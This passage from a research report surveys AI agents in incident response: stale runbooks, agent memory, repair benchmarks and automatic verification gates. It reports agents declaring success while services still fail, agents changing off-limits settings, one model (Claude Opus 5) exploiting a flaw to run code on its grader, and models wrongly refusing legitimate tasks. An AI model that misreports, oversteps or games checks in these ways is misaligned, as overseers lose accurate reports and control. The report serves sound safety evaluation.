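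The results don't transfer directly to runbooks. A model may have learned in training that a medical guideline has changed, but no training data contains the capacity of the shop's standby, so the shop's agent has less knowledge of its own to check a runbook against. But the agent can query telemetry and find that the standby handles only 4,000 requests a second, which the models in these tests couldn't do.

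### When guidance helps

These problems don't justify withholding runbooks from agents or engineers. Unnikrishnan and colleagues report that engineers at Microsoft restored service about 2.3 times faster in severe incidents that had a linked runbook. This is a correlation, and the paper doesn't state how many incidents it is based on. Teams write runbooks for faults they have seen before, and familiar faults take less time to fix whether or not anyone opens the runbook.

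Odmark and colleagues made a similar mistake, then corrected it. In production records, their agent appeared to do 19% better on incidents for which it had found relevant notes. But relevant notes exist only for the kinds of incident the agent has already handled, and those are easier for it. When the researchers ran the same faults with retrieval on and off, 60 times each, the gain shrank to 3.9 points out of 100, which could have been due to chance.

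The notes helped in one scenario, where a program was failing because its stored credentials lacked a required entry. Nearly all the closest notes described that fault. Retrieval raised the agent's score by 6 to 11 points in every test of this scenario, and the differences were statistically significant. Access to five notes was enough to get this benefit. For the processor fault, most of the notes described something else, and a larger collection brought no improvement.

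*The Long Game* (Li, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Its agent writes an account of each incident it resolves and consults these accounts later, which cut the average time to resolve a fault by 38%. However, the accounts came from an earlier run on the same test faults. The result therefore shows how valuable an exact precedent is, but provides little evidence about new faults or systems that have changed in the meantime.

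### When agents write their own guidance

FixItFlow generates runbooks from the records of past incidents. To prevent invented instructions, it must copy every command character by character from an engineer's comment. Even so, only 42% of 26 engineers rated the results positively for factual accuracy, and 23% for completeness. A command copied exactly from a two-year-old comment may still be as obsolete as a runbook from that time.

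The Kiro team's agent stores corrections from engineers and includes them in every later session. At one point, the software that saved these lessons accepted whatever text was waiting when a session ended. Somarouthu recounts that interrupted sessions therefore saved raw ticket comments, which the agent treated as operational wisdom in later sessions.

Ticket comments contain guesses, many of them wrong. An engineer at the shop might write "looks like hardware again, maybe move to standby" in the first minutes of an incident, and the system might save this as a lesson. The next agent to see slow payments would then suspect the hardware. If the system also saved that agent's report, a third agent would find two records that agree, although both come from the same guess.

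The Kiro team now checks that each lesson has the right structure before saving it, and a nightly job prunes the collection. The structure check would have blocked the raw comments, but a wrong lesson in the right format would still pass. In another case, one outdated line in a reference document spread to several tickets before a human noticed. Since then, when a session goes wrong, the engineers look for the document that misled the agent and correct it.

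D'Antonio and Xie recommend the stricter rule of keeping the agent from reading its own feedback directly. They warn that an agent that can read its own mistakes will "convince itself to suggest bad solutions". A complete ban would give up the kind of benefit that Li and colleagues measured.

Microsoft's agent for Azure is more permissive. It automatically generates memories from past sessions and stores them alongside the runbooks that customers upload. Engineers can also save facts in a chat. The examples in Microsoft's *Memory & Knowledge* include the number of computing clusters in production and the time a database takes to switch to its backup. Either could change at the next reorganisation. Users can delete an outdated entry with a "forget" command, but only if someone remembers that it exists.

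A compromise is to store a lesson only with a verified outcome. Odmark and colleagues label each past incident as resolved, made worse or inconclusive, and they keep the failures so that an agent can learn what not to do. They also mark an incident as inconclusive if the agent's explanation during the investigation differs from its final diagnosis, even when the repair worked. This guards against repairs that worked by luck, but not against temporary ones. A restart would clear the memory of the shop's payment service for a while, so a check ten minutes later would record a success, and the agent would learn to restart a service that needed a rollback.

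Outsiders can also plant misleading text in the logs that an agent reads. Bilal and colleagues include compromised operational evidence among the threats to such systems.

### What to attach to a runbook

Zhao and colleagues argue that a retrieved procedure has to retain information about its scope and freshness, because a change in the system can make the procedure unsafe. In practice, this means storing that information with the procedure's text. The table applies the usual remedies to the shop.

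| Remedy | How it would help the shop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner | Somebody has the job of revising the runbook when the standby shrinks | Changes by another team that the owner never hears about |
| Version numbers, with only the latest version in the index | The agent cannot retrieve a superseded runbook | A latest version that nobody has updated |
| Date of the last successful test | Engineers see that nobody has tried the move for two years | Anything that changed after the test, even if it took place last week |
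| Stated preconditions | The runbook requires a hardware failure and enough room on the standby | Conditions that the writer did not think of |
| An expiry date | The runbook leaves the index until someone has checked it | Changes before that date, while sound runbooks may vanish when someone needs them |
| Storing only verified outcomes | A guess in a ticket does not become a lesson | Repairs that work only for a while |

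Tracking document versions can make answers more accurate. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* cites VersionRAG, a system that records how each document has changed. VersionRAG answered 90% of questions about versioned documents correctly, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval. But it can only help where a newer version exists, and the shop has only one runbook.

Having the search favour recent documents avoids the manual work, but it removes some current guidance along with the outdated. When Ouyang and colleagues did this, the share of questions for which the top five results included an outdated document fell from 88% to 50%, and the share with a current document fell from 87% to 70%. A document's age is a poor guide to whether it is still correct. A five-year-old runbook for a rare disaster may still be right in every detail, and correcting a typo can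 give an obsolete one a recent date. Ahmed and colleagues tried a milder method that combines recency with relevance. It reduced the share of answers spoiled by outdated documents by 5 to 10 percentage points, but only when the dates were accurate.

Preconditions seem the most useful addition for the shop because they cover both the shrunken standby and the mistaken cause. SuperDRI already stores them. Its collection of more than 10,000 linked problems and actions, drawn from over 1,300 incidents, can include an action's preconditions, its expected outcome and a link to the original ticket. An engineer who doubts a step can follow the link to see which fault it was meant for.

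Writing preconditions takes effort, and teams that struggle to update a runbook's steps may not keep its preconditions up to date either. A model can also read a condition and fail to act on it, just as the largest model in the Wikipedia test sometimes used a passage it had identified as outdated. The condition protects the shop more reliably if an automatic check enforces it.

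## How often do AI systems get the cause or the repair wrong?

Even with current documents, an AI system can misread the telemetry, or find the cause and then choose a repair that doesn't work. Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems with known answers, to measure how often these errors happen. Usually they break a test system on purpose and let an AI system investigate it.

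Benchmark scores range from almost 100% to almost zero, largely because the benchmarks define success differently. Recent models are often good at naming the program where a fault lies, but they do much worse when they have to restore the service without side effects and keep it working after a restart.

### Right answers without the evidence

In the original OpenRCA benchmark, from 2025, models had to find the root cause of a failure from tens of gigabytes of telemetry. Even strong models solved well under half of the cases, according to *DataTrace* (2026), which presents a similar test for faults in data. OpenRCA scored only the final answer, so a lucky guess scored as well as a careful diagnosis.

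Its successor, OpenRCA 2.0 (2026), also tests the reasoning. It records how each fault spread from one program to the next and checks whether a diagnosis follows that chain. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026), a study of how diagnostic agents go wrong, quotes the results without naming the models. Agents identified a correct service 76.0% of the time but followed a verified path only 61.5% of the time. At least 19% of the correct answers therefore lacked a correct account of how the fault caused the symptoms.

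That account matters when someone has to act. An agent at the shop could correctly name the payment service as the source of the failure but wrongly blame its hardware. An engineer who believed this would replace the servers and install the same leaking release on the new ones.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) summarises two other benchmarks that support the same conclusion, again without naming the models. Cloud-OpsBench consists of 754 diagnostic problems, which agents investigate through saved snapshots of a broken system. The agents' accuracy on the root cause was 76%, but only 38% of the diagnoses had complete evidence behind them. ORCA-bench has 884 incidents and 195 controls in which nothing is wrong. The weakest model invented an implausible root cause in 40% of its reports, which doesn't show how often a good model does the same.

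A diagnosis made without full evidence can still be right, and experienced engineers also recognise faults from a few signs. But an on-call engineer who has to approve a repair needs evidence to check, because otherwise they can't tell whether the diagnosis is correct until someone tries the repair.

There are also errors that no model could avoid. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) sorts wrong answers on the original OpenRCA into "reasoning gaps", where the telemetry contained the decisive signal but the model missed it or drew the wrong conclusion, and "data ambiguity", where no available source contained the signal. A better model can fix the first kind of error, but the second requires monitoring that records the decisive event.

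### Correlation mistaken for cause

In a March 2026 talk, *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, who works on reliability at Anthropic, describes a diagnostic error that the company's AI model, Claude, makes repeatedly. The servers that run Claude store intermediate results for text they have already processed. If they lose this cache, they have to process a great deal of text again, which takes computing power that nobody has set aside. On the monitoring graph, requests roughly double when errors appear, and later both fall together. From this, Claude concludes that demand has grown and the service needs more servers, when the actual cause is the broken cache.

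Palcuie has corrected Claude on this point six or seven times. A note in Claude's standing instructions fixes the problem for this incident, but Palcuie expects the same confusion "in the other 99 situations".

The shop's agent could easily make this mistake, because checkout's retries push up traffic to the payment service just as errors rise. An agent that blames the traffic would add servers, which would only delay the failure.

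People also mistake correlation for causation. Palcuie admits that engineers who see two lines on a graph move together tend to blame the latest release, and that a newcomer would readily accept Claude's explanation. But someone who has been through the same outage several times knows to check the cache.

The talk also describes a success on New Year's Eve, when Claude investigated a rise in server errors and found a bug in the code that processes images. It then found that about 200 accounts were all sending exactly 22 images, and traced them to a group of roughly 4,000 accounts created in the same way. It concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie would have reported a software bug and stopped there. On this evidence, he considers language models superhuman at gathering signals but not trustworthy at interpreting them. This is one engineer's experience with models from early 2026 and earlier,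 and it doesn't provide an error rate.

### A correct diagnosis and an invalid repair

Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, measured how often a correct diagnosis leads to a usable repair. Their benchmark, R2Act, contains 302 faults of eight kinds, which they injected into six programs in a demonstration web shop. The shop ran on Kubernetes, widely used software that starts, restarts and scales programs across a group of machines. Models received logs, events, measurements and the state of the system. They had to name the failing program and the type of fault, then choose an operation (such as a restart), its target and any other details it required. A repair was valid if it matched one the researchers had listed for that incident.

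The table shows the results for five model families with retrieval. Qi and colleagues do not give the model versions. The last column covers only the incidents in which the model got both the program and the type of fault right.

| Model family | Named the right program | Chose a valid repair | Invalid repair after a correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek | 91.4% | 53.0% | 43.5% |
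| Kimi | 99.0% | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax | 98.3% | 36.8% | 62.0% |

Without retrieval, the same families chose an invalid repair for 59% to 75% of the incidents they had diagnosed correctly.

One reason for the gap is that a correct diagnosis doesn't fully determine the repair. Suppose a program returns errors because someone changed the rule that directs traffic to it. A model may correctly name the program and the type of fault, then propose a restart, which would leave the bad rule in place. To test how often a correct diagnosis is enough, the researchers fed the correct diagnoses into a simple lookup table with one standard repair for each type of fault. Its repairs were valid in 59.9% of cases, about the same as the best model's. In the remaining cases, the right repair depended on details such as which setting had changed or how much memory a program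 was allowed to use.

The headline figures probably overstate the gap. Of the 302 incidents, 96 involved DNS, the system that translates a program's name into a network address. All five models scored zero on repairs for these, even though they named the right program in 88% to 100% of them. Qwen's plans often left out the connection that needed repair, a detail an engineer might have filled in. Without the DNS incidents, the share of valid repairs would be about 88% for GLM, 71% for Qwen and 54% for MiniMax. The models handled some other faults perfectly or nearly so, particularly those that require restarting a program or running more copies of it.

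The researchers also ran Qwen's plans on a live system, and all 146 valid plans restored the service. But a recovery counted only if the plan was already on the researchers' list, so the trial cannot show whether some of the "invalid" repairs would also have worked.

A repair can also fix the fault but do damage elsewhere. DBA-Bench (Fu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 106 problems on live databases. It reports that human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system. R2Act and Incident-Arena have no human comparison, so their scores don't show whether AI does better or worse than an on-call engineer. Without knowing which model the best system in DBA-Bench used, it is hard to tell how far the 17.9% applies to the newest models.

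Vague instructions make overreach more likely. Ji and colleagues (2026) deliberately gave coding agents incomplete instructions for DevOps work (building, releasing and operating software). According to Fu and colleagues, the agents overstepped a limit on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs. These figures don't apply to well-specified tasks, but requests during an outage are often vague. For example, "Get checkout working again" doesn't specify whether an agent may delete stored sessions or restart a database that other services share.

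### Why a quiet alert proves little

The obvious sign that a repair has succeeded is that the alert stops, and some benchmarks use a test of this kind. ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab does so when every service is running after the repair.

An alert can clear without a proper repair, as it would if someone restarted the shop's leaking payment service. Deleting a queue of unprocessed orders also makes the service look healthy, but the orders are lost. Turning away most customers would reduce the load enough to clear an alert for slow payments. Zhao and colleagues consider recovery complete only when the service meets its objective again and the queues behind it have returned to an acceptable state.

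Fu and colleagues showed how a brief check can mislead an agent. They altered one of their tasks so that an outside process broke the database again about once a second, which made a lasting repair impossible. In 11 of 17 attempts, the agent reported that it had solved the problem. Each time, it had tested the database with a single write, which happened to succeed just before the fault returned. The agent had not lied about what it saw, but it had checked once when it needed to keep watching. On the unaltered task, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 attempts.

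### Incident-Arena's two checks

Incident-Arena tests recovery more strictly. Its 20 tasks use three applications. Thirteen use a workplace chat service built to imitate Slack, and the rest use two real open-source products, business management software (six tasks) and an online shop (one). Each task runs on a live Kubernetes system with simulated users. The agent has an hour, can read measurements and logs, and has limited permission to make changes.

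When the agent declares that it has finished, or runs out of time, its repair has to pass two checks:

- **The outcome gate** measures errors, delays and successfully handled requests for three minutes while new traffic arrives. The limits come from measurements of the healthy system.
- **The safety gate** restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, then checks whether the repair is still in place. It also checks that protected data is intact and that the agent changed nothing outside the task's limits.

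Both gates check the result with fixed rules, not an AI model. For every task, Fu and colleagues confirmed that their reference repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

The study ran ten models three times at each available reasoning setting, for 3,000 trials in total. GPT-6 Astra had the best pass rate, 64.3%, at its second-highest setting. However, the task-by-task results for that setting come to 60.0%. The next table averages over all settings.

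| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 20 tasks. The 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%, and the one for Claude Opus 5.5 overlaps most of it. GPT-6 Astra is also inconsistent. Its estimated chance of passing the same task three times in a row is 41%, averaged over the tasks. A company therefore can't assume that an agent that fixed a fault once will fix it again when it recurs.

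The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-6 Astra passed every trial of a task in which new records and background jobs fail, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed none. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 87% of trials of another task, in which messages slow down and then storage does, while GPT-6 Astra passed none. A company that picks the model with the best average could end up with the worst one for its most common fault.

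#### How the repairs failed

Across all models, 1,139 trials passed both gates and 1,236 passed only one. A benchmark with a single gate would have counted some of those 1,236 failures as successes.

Fu and colleagues sorted the failures by cause. A trial can appear in more than one row.

| What went wrong | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| The fault, or damage it had done, was still there | 809 |
| The repair did not survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
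| The agent declared success while the service was still failing | 756 |
| The agent changed a setting that was off limits | 448 |
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 |

Incomplete repairs were common on the 12 tasks with several faults. The agent carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 trials, and 15 of those trials passed. It declared the job complete in 549 of the 595. An engineer who relied on the agent's report would have closed nearly all of these incidents too soon.

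Agents often found the right action but still failed the trial. They took their first correct step after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 1,638 trials they carried out every step of the reference repair, but only 59% of those trials passed. About half of the other 672 failed only the outcome gate. In some of these, a queue was still draining or a restart was still under way. More often, the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that the agent also needed to clean up.

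Most of the rest failed a safety check, typically because the agent kept making changes. In 38 trials, it repaired a pool of database connections, then raised the pool above its permitted limit. In 145, it moved a maintenance job from one unsafe time to another. Agents that made no further changes after the full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for agents that kept making changes.

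Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle with knowing when to stop. On the tasks where a comparison was possible, agents that declared success within two minutes of their last correct action scored an average of 20 points higher than those that waited at least five minutes. But the delay may be a result of the trouble rather than its cause, because an agent whose repair has worked can stop at once, while one that still sees errors will keep trying. The sounder lesson is therefore to keep watching the service without changing it, rather than to hurry the agents.

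More reasoning made little difference to the pass rate. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, it rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, a gain that could be due to chance. The cost per trial more than doubled.

Some failures had little to do with engineering skill. Models occasionally refused a task because their security safeguards wrongly flagged it as hacking, and the task counted as failed if the model still refused after three retries. Scores can also be inflated. In an earlier version of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 exploited a flaw to run its own code on the machine that graded it. Fu and colleagues blamed this on a poorly built environment that lacked what the agent needed to submit its work.

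### Background noise and overlapping faults

The 90 problems in *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) include hardware and operating-system faults, several faults at once, and harmless disturbances that serve as distractions, such as a program that crashes and recovers by itself. The researchers tested three agents with models including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agents correctly diagnosed 38.1% to 72.6% of the problems and mitigated 40.4% to 78.5%.

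In SREGym, the top score for repair is higher than for diagnosis, the reverse of what Qi and colleagues found. The scoring probably explains much of this. A diagnosis has to satisfy at least seven of nine questions, including whether it gives concrete details such as the wrong port number. An AI model answers these questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 samples. A repair passes if the fault is gone and the system is healthy. SREGym doesn't test whether the repair survives a restart, as Incident-Arena does. That difference also helps explain why older models reached 78.5% in SREGym while newer ones did not get past 65% in Incident-Arena.

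Performance differed by up to 40% between types of failure. The agents did well on faults in the applications and worse on faults in deeper layers. When several things had gone wrong, they tended to stop after finding part of the explanation.

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, made the workload far heavier. They injected about 60 faults into a running service over an hour, with about six active at a time on average. No one told the agents when a fault began. Every two minutes an agent got a turn of up to 110 seconds, with a record of all alerts so far. For each fault it could earn a third of a point for linking the right alerts to an incident (a), another for naming the exact cause (b), and the last for repairing it (c). Later steps counted only if the earlier ones were correct:

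score = 100 × average over all faults of (a + ab + abc) / 3

Each letter is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The full formula also halves the score if an agent attempts a forbidden operation, but none did.

The best of ten methods, which scored 41.3, used Kimi K2.5 with a system that groups alerts by fixed rules and consults the model once per turn. A rule-based runbook with no language model came second with 33.5, ahead of every other method with either Kimi K2.5 or the second model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents often linked the right alerts, and the best method located 49% of the causes, but no method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults.

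The test's time limits may have affected that last figure. Each fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes, and later repairs earned no credit. In one case, the coding agent Claude Code identified the affected program but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the system rejected. When it finally made the right repair, rolling back the faulty version, only about two minutes remained before the fault disappeared. In a real outage the fault would have persisted, and the rollback might have worked. The researchers also intended the pace to be harsher than a normal hour in production, and kept the cost of each run under $8. With only five faults in a run, one Kimi K2.5 agent completed all three steps for 16.7% of them, compared with none in the full marathon, although the shorter runs differed in other ways too.

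Tian and colleagues also measured whether the agents helped users, by comparing each run with one in which nobody intervened. With Kimi K2.5, an agent that wrote a single repair plan per turn left users with 50% more failed or slow service than doing nothing. The same agent with GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly better than doing nothing. Each result is an average of only three runs, so chance may account for part of the difference. Even so, a wrong repair can evidently be worse than none, and scoring only the diagnoses would not measure that harm.

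### From injected faults to real ones

Researchers inject faults so that they know the right answer and can repeat the test. Production failures, however, have causes nobody planned. Zhao and colleagues conclude that benchmarks with injected faults can show which system is more accurate, but not how a system would behave in a production failure.

The way faults are injected affects what counts as a repair. Some tools create symptoms from outside the system, for example by delaying network traffic. Clark and colleagues object that these symptoms may go away only when the tool stops, so the agent has no underlying fault to fix. R2Act uses such a tool, which may have contributed to the zero scores for DNS. SREGym instead introduces actual faults, such as a wrong setting or a bug in the code.

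The choice of test cases also affects the results. Qi and colleagues left out test runs with unstable faults or incomplete records. This makes the scoring fair, but intermittent faults and missing records are normal in real incidents. Their models also had to choose from only 48 combinations of program and fault type, which helps explain why diagnosis was almost perfect in R2Act and much worse in OpenRCA.

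SRE-Marathon's faults are closer to those seen in production. Tian and colleagues matched their mix of faults to a 2022 study of severe incidents at a large cloud service, in which faulty code and configuration together accounted for 39.5% of incidents. Many of the faults are introduced through plausible code changes that pass the usual pre-release tests. The shop's memory leak would fit this pattern.

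Tests with injected faults can be easier than real incidents, but they can also be harder. Agents in these benchmarks usually lack the colleagues, past incidents and company knowledge they could draw on at work, and their time limits can be severe. An agent may therefore perform better or worse in production than it does on a benchmark.

Replaying a company's own past incidents gives a more realistic mix of faults. But a replay has the benefit of hindsight, because the investigation is over, and it can't show how the service would have responded to a different repair. Zhao and colleagues argue that only a controlled comparison in production that measures both recovery and harm can show that a system improves outcomes. Google's finding that suggested hypotheses cut the time to mitigate by 10% comes close to this standard, but it concerns advice to engineers. Two of the systems that Zhao and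 colleagues audited can change a service, but neither had this kind of evidence.

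## What can be checked automatically before an action runs?

Agents often choose the wrong repair even after a correct diagnosis, so a company that gives them write access needs verification gates. Automatic gates check who is requesting an action, which rules apply and what state the system is in.

### Separating the agent from the controls

In the design Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, Google's AI Operator chooses a mitigation and sends a request to a separate service, Actus, to carry it out.

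Actus gives the agent a list of available mitigations, such as moving traffic or adding capacity. When the agent picks one, Actus fills in the details to produce a concrete plan. It then confirms that the action targets an open incident, checks for other actions already under way, and does a mandatory dry run. If the plan passes, Actus executes it and keeps querying the infrastructure to see whether it worked.

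Actus can also downgrade a request instead of approving or rejecting it. If an agent asks to act without approval and Actus finds a raised risk score or an unusual state in production, it sends the request to an engineer. Google's risk assessment covers current deployments, other incidents, the time of day and the remaining error budget. The time of day matters because taking a site out of service may be harmless on a quiet night but dangerous at the regional peak.

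A serious outage is almost always an unusual state, so the downgrade probably sends engineers the most requests when they are busiest. The paper gives no figures on how often Actus rejects or downgrades a request, or how often those decisions are correct.

*AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that divides the roles further. Its Observer plans the investigation but cannot run commands, and its Probe can run only read-only commands. Its Executor can change the system, but only with commands from an approved list, and it can have the Probe check the target again before acting. AOI solved 66.3% of the 86 tasks in the AIOpsLab benchmark in at least one of five attempts, compared with 41.9% for the best earlier system. Separating the roles evidently doesn't prevent good results, but it may not explain them, because AOI also handles its evidence differently. The score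 also doesn't measure how much damage the separation prevented.

### Identity and permissions

Employees said that the AI agent in the Cost Explorer outage had worked with the engineer's permissions. Google forbids this and gives its agents their own identities, with only the permissions they need, when they need them. Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that without these limits, a single errant prompt could bring down Google's services worldwide. Separate identities also prevent agents from taking actions reserved for people, and let investigators see afterwards whether a person or an agent made a change.

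Permissions are coarse, however. In Kubernetes, a permission rule names a type of object and an operation. One example in the Kubernetes documentation lets its holder patch (partly change) Deployments, the objects that describe how a program should run. An agent at the shop with this permission could return the payment service to its previous version. It could also reduce the number of running copies to zero, because the rule doesn't restrict what the change contains.

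The identity check would not stop the shop's move to the standby region, because an agent whose job includes moving traffic needs permission to do so.

### Written policy

Companies can restrict what a change can contain by writing their rules as a program that checks every request, an approach called policy-as-code. Zhao and colleagues recommend it because engineers can review the rules and track their versions like any other code.

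Kubernetes applies policies in a stage called admission, after confirming permission and before storing the change. Programs called admission controllers can reject the request or modify it, for example by filling in a missing value. A company can add its own rules through webhooks, which are calls from Kubernetes to a program the company runs. The shop could use a webhook to reject any change that would leave the payment service with fewer than three copies.

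Kubernetes also checks the form of a request. By default, if an agent misspells the name of a setting, the server drops that setting, carries out the rest of the request and returns a warning. The agent might then report that it had set a memory limit when it had not. In strict mode, the server rejects the whole request. The standard command-line tool uses strict mode by default, but agents that contact the server another way have to ask for it.

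A policy check that covers only the request can still approve a harmful action. For example, the shop might have a rule that allows traffic to move to the standby during an incident. The proposed move is well formed, comes from an authorised agent and complies with the rule, so it would pass.

### Preconditions

The fact that would stop the move is the size of the standby, which the shop can check with one comparison:

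current load on the standby + traffic to be moved ≤ safe capacity of the standby

If the standby is idle, it can take only 4,000 of the 10,000, so the traffic stays where it is. The runbook's approval doesn't change the result because the comparison doesn't use the runbook. Google's safeguard for moving traffic out of a site also checks the available capacity first.

This is why a check on the live system can catch outdated guidance even when a better search would not. No text at the shop records that the standby has shrunk, but the capacity check compares the action with the system's current state. The check would work just as well if the runbook were current but written for another fault, or if the model had invented the step. It also needs less upkeep, since one check on moving traffic protects against mistakes in every runbook that recommends moving traffic.

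The check is reliable only if its capacity figure is accurate. If the figure comes from a configuration file as old as the runbook, it will be 10,000 and the move will pass. Multiplying the number of healthy servers by the load each can handle is safer, but someone has to measure that load, and a release with a resource leak may lower it hour by hour.

The check also covers only what its writers thought of. The standby runs the same faulty release, but the check would still allow the shop to move 4,000 requests a second there. An engineer would have needed to write another rule to block moving traffic to a region with a suspect release, and a third to cover the reporting jobs that someone has to pause on the standby.

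The check will sometimes reject an action that would help. If a fire destroyed the main region, a strict rule would block an attempt to move all 10,000 requests a second to a region that can serve only 4,000, even though serving 4,000 would be much better than serving none. A better check would calculate how much traffic fits, allow that amount and leave the rest to an engineer.

#### Instructing an agent to look is not enough

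A company could tell its agent to check the live system before acting. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with coding agents, which keep notes from one task to the next. A typical wrong note listed a branch (a line of development in a shared code store) as unprotected, although the rules now forbade overwriting it. The researchers gave an agent 150 tasks and varied a single note.

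| Condition | Correct and safe result | Unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct note | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong note | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Note removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong note, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the note prevented most of the unsafe actions, but the agent still failed more than half the tasks because it lacked information it needed. This is another reason not to remove all runbooks when some are bad.

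In a further comparison, the researchers told the agent to inspect the current state but let it decide when and what to inspect. It did so in 105 of 150 cases. Across all 150, it took an unsafe action in 15.3%, and 42.0% of the results were correct and safe. StateWise, which requires verification, took no unsafe actions in this comparison, and 88.7% of its results were correct.

StateWise finds which stored notes an action depends on by changing or removing one note at a time and having the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that note. StateWise then checks those notes with read-only queries, or asks the developer if the question is about intent. It corrects any wrong notes and has the agent make a new plan. If it cannot resolve a question, it does not let the action run.

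If the shop's capacity check blocks the move but nobody fixes the runbook, the next agent will propose the same move. Peng and colleagues tested whether correcting a note helps with later tasks, using 32 sequences of four tasks in which the first task could trigger a correction. In 90.6% of the sequences, the agent completed all three later tasks correctly and safely. The tests were simpler than a real incident because each case contained one defective note and the researchers simulated the developers' answers.

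### Open incidents and clashing changes

Actus requires an open incident, which stops an agent from acting on an alert that engineers have already resolved, or on no alert at all. This requirement does not ensure that the action suits the incident, so the shop's move would pass.

The check for concurrent actions deals with changes that are safe separately but harmful together. For example, an engineer might restart the standby's servers just as the agent sends traffic there. Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for building infrastructure from written descriptions, prevents some clashes with a lock that makes other runs on the same infrastructure wait. Users can switch the lock off, which HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* calls dangerous if others might be working at the same time. The lock also can't stop an engineer from changing a setting by hand outside Terraform.

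Kubernetes gives each stored object a version number. A program replacing an object sends back the number it read, and the server rejects the request if the object has changed since. This check covers only the object being replaced. The shop's agent could have the latest version of the traffic rule but outdated information about the standby, where someone had removed half the servers a minute earlier, because Kubernetes stores those separately.

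### What a dry run predicts

When a user requests a dry run, Kubernetes processes the change as usual but stops before storing it. The response shows the object as it would have been stored, or the error that would have prevented it. This catches malformed requests, exceeded quotas and policy violations. A company's own policy program might have side effects, such as writing to another system, so it has to declare that it supports dry runs. If it has not, the server rejects the dry run, according to Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature.

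A Kubernetes dry run requires the same permission as the real change, so an agent with only read access can't preview its own proposal. Google's arrangement avoids this problem because a service such as Actus can hold the permission and perform the dry run for the agent.

The larger limitation is that a dry run doesn't start anything. Knative, an add-on for running programs on Kubernetes, warns its users that a dry run launches no programs and contacts no outside systems. For the shop, a dry run would confirm that the new traffic rule is valid but would not show that the standby would collapse under the load.

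Terraform's equivalent is a plan. The tool reads the current state of the infrastructure, compares it with the written description and lists what it would create, change or delete. If the agent in the Cost Explorer case had used Terraform, a plan would have listed the deletion, but not how many customers depended on the deleted part. Users can also skip reading the current state to speed up planning, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or wrong.

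Plans can also go out of date. By default, Terraform makes a fresh plan just before it applies changes. It can instead apply a saved plan, which guarantees that it makes exactly the changes a reviewer approved, "even if the configuration or the state of the real infrastructure has changed" since then, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*. Terraform does reject some saved plans as stale, a problem that users discuss in the forum thread *Showing what has changed on stale plan* (2021). Even so, a company that saves plans for approval is somewhat less certain that the approved changes still make sense when they run.

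#### Simulating the effect

A simulation can estimate consequences that a dry run leaves out. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a system called GuardedAct that tries each proposed action on a simplified copy of the service. The copy replays the last five minutes of telemetry, and the system estimates how much the action would harm the programs within three steps of its target, giving more weight to those with more traffic. It then calculates a confidence score:

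confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

B is the estimated harm, and Bmax is the highest B among the actions being considered for the same incident. The value r, from 0 to 1, measures how easily engineers can reverse that type of action. GuardedAct runs an action automatically if it scores at least 0.6, and otherwise sends it to a person.

The researchers injected five kinds of fault into a demonstration social network over 500 trials. When a language model acted directly, its repairs degraded 25.6% of the services that had been healthy. Limiting the model to five types of action, without simulation, reduced this to 14.2%. The full system, GuardedAct, reduced it to 5.2%, so more than half the improvement came from limiting the types of action. GuardedAct also restored service more often, in 87.4% of trials compared with 64.0%. However, it sent 35% of its actions to people, and the simulation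 took about eight seconds per action. The model was only about as capable as GPT-4, so a current model might do less damage even without these measures.

The formula gives some odd results for the shop. Moving traffic has an r of 0.30. If the move is the most harmful action under consideration, it scores 0.30 and goes to an engineer. If the agent also proposes something twice as harmful, the same move scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.65 and runs automatically. Reversing a configuration change has an r of 0.90, so it scores at least 0.90 however much harm the simulation predicts. A fixed limit on B would avoid both problems.

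Cai and colleagues also acknowledge that if the diagnosis is wrong, an action that targets the wrong service may look safe in the simulation and still run.

### When a check is out of date: DynamoDB, October 2025

Every check runs before the action, so the system can change in between. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of this weakness in AI agents, calls it a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. An agent reads a fact about the system, an attacker or another process changes it, and the agent acts as if it were still true.

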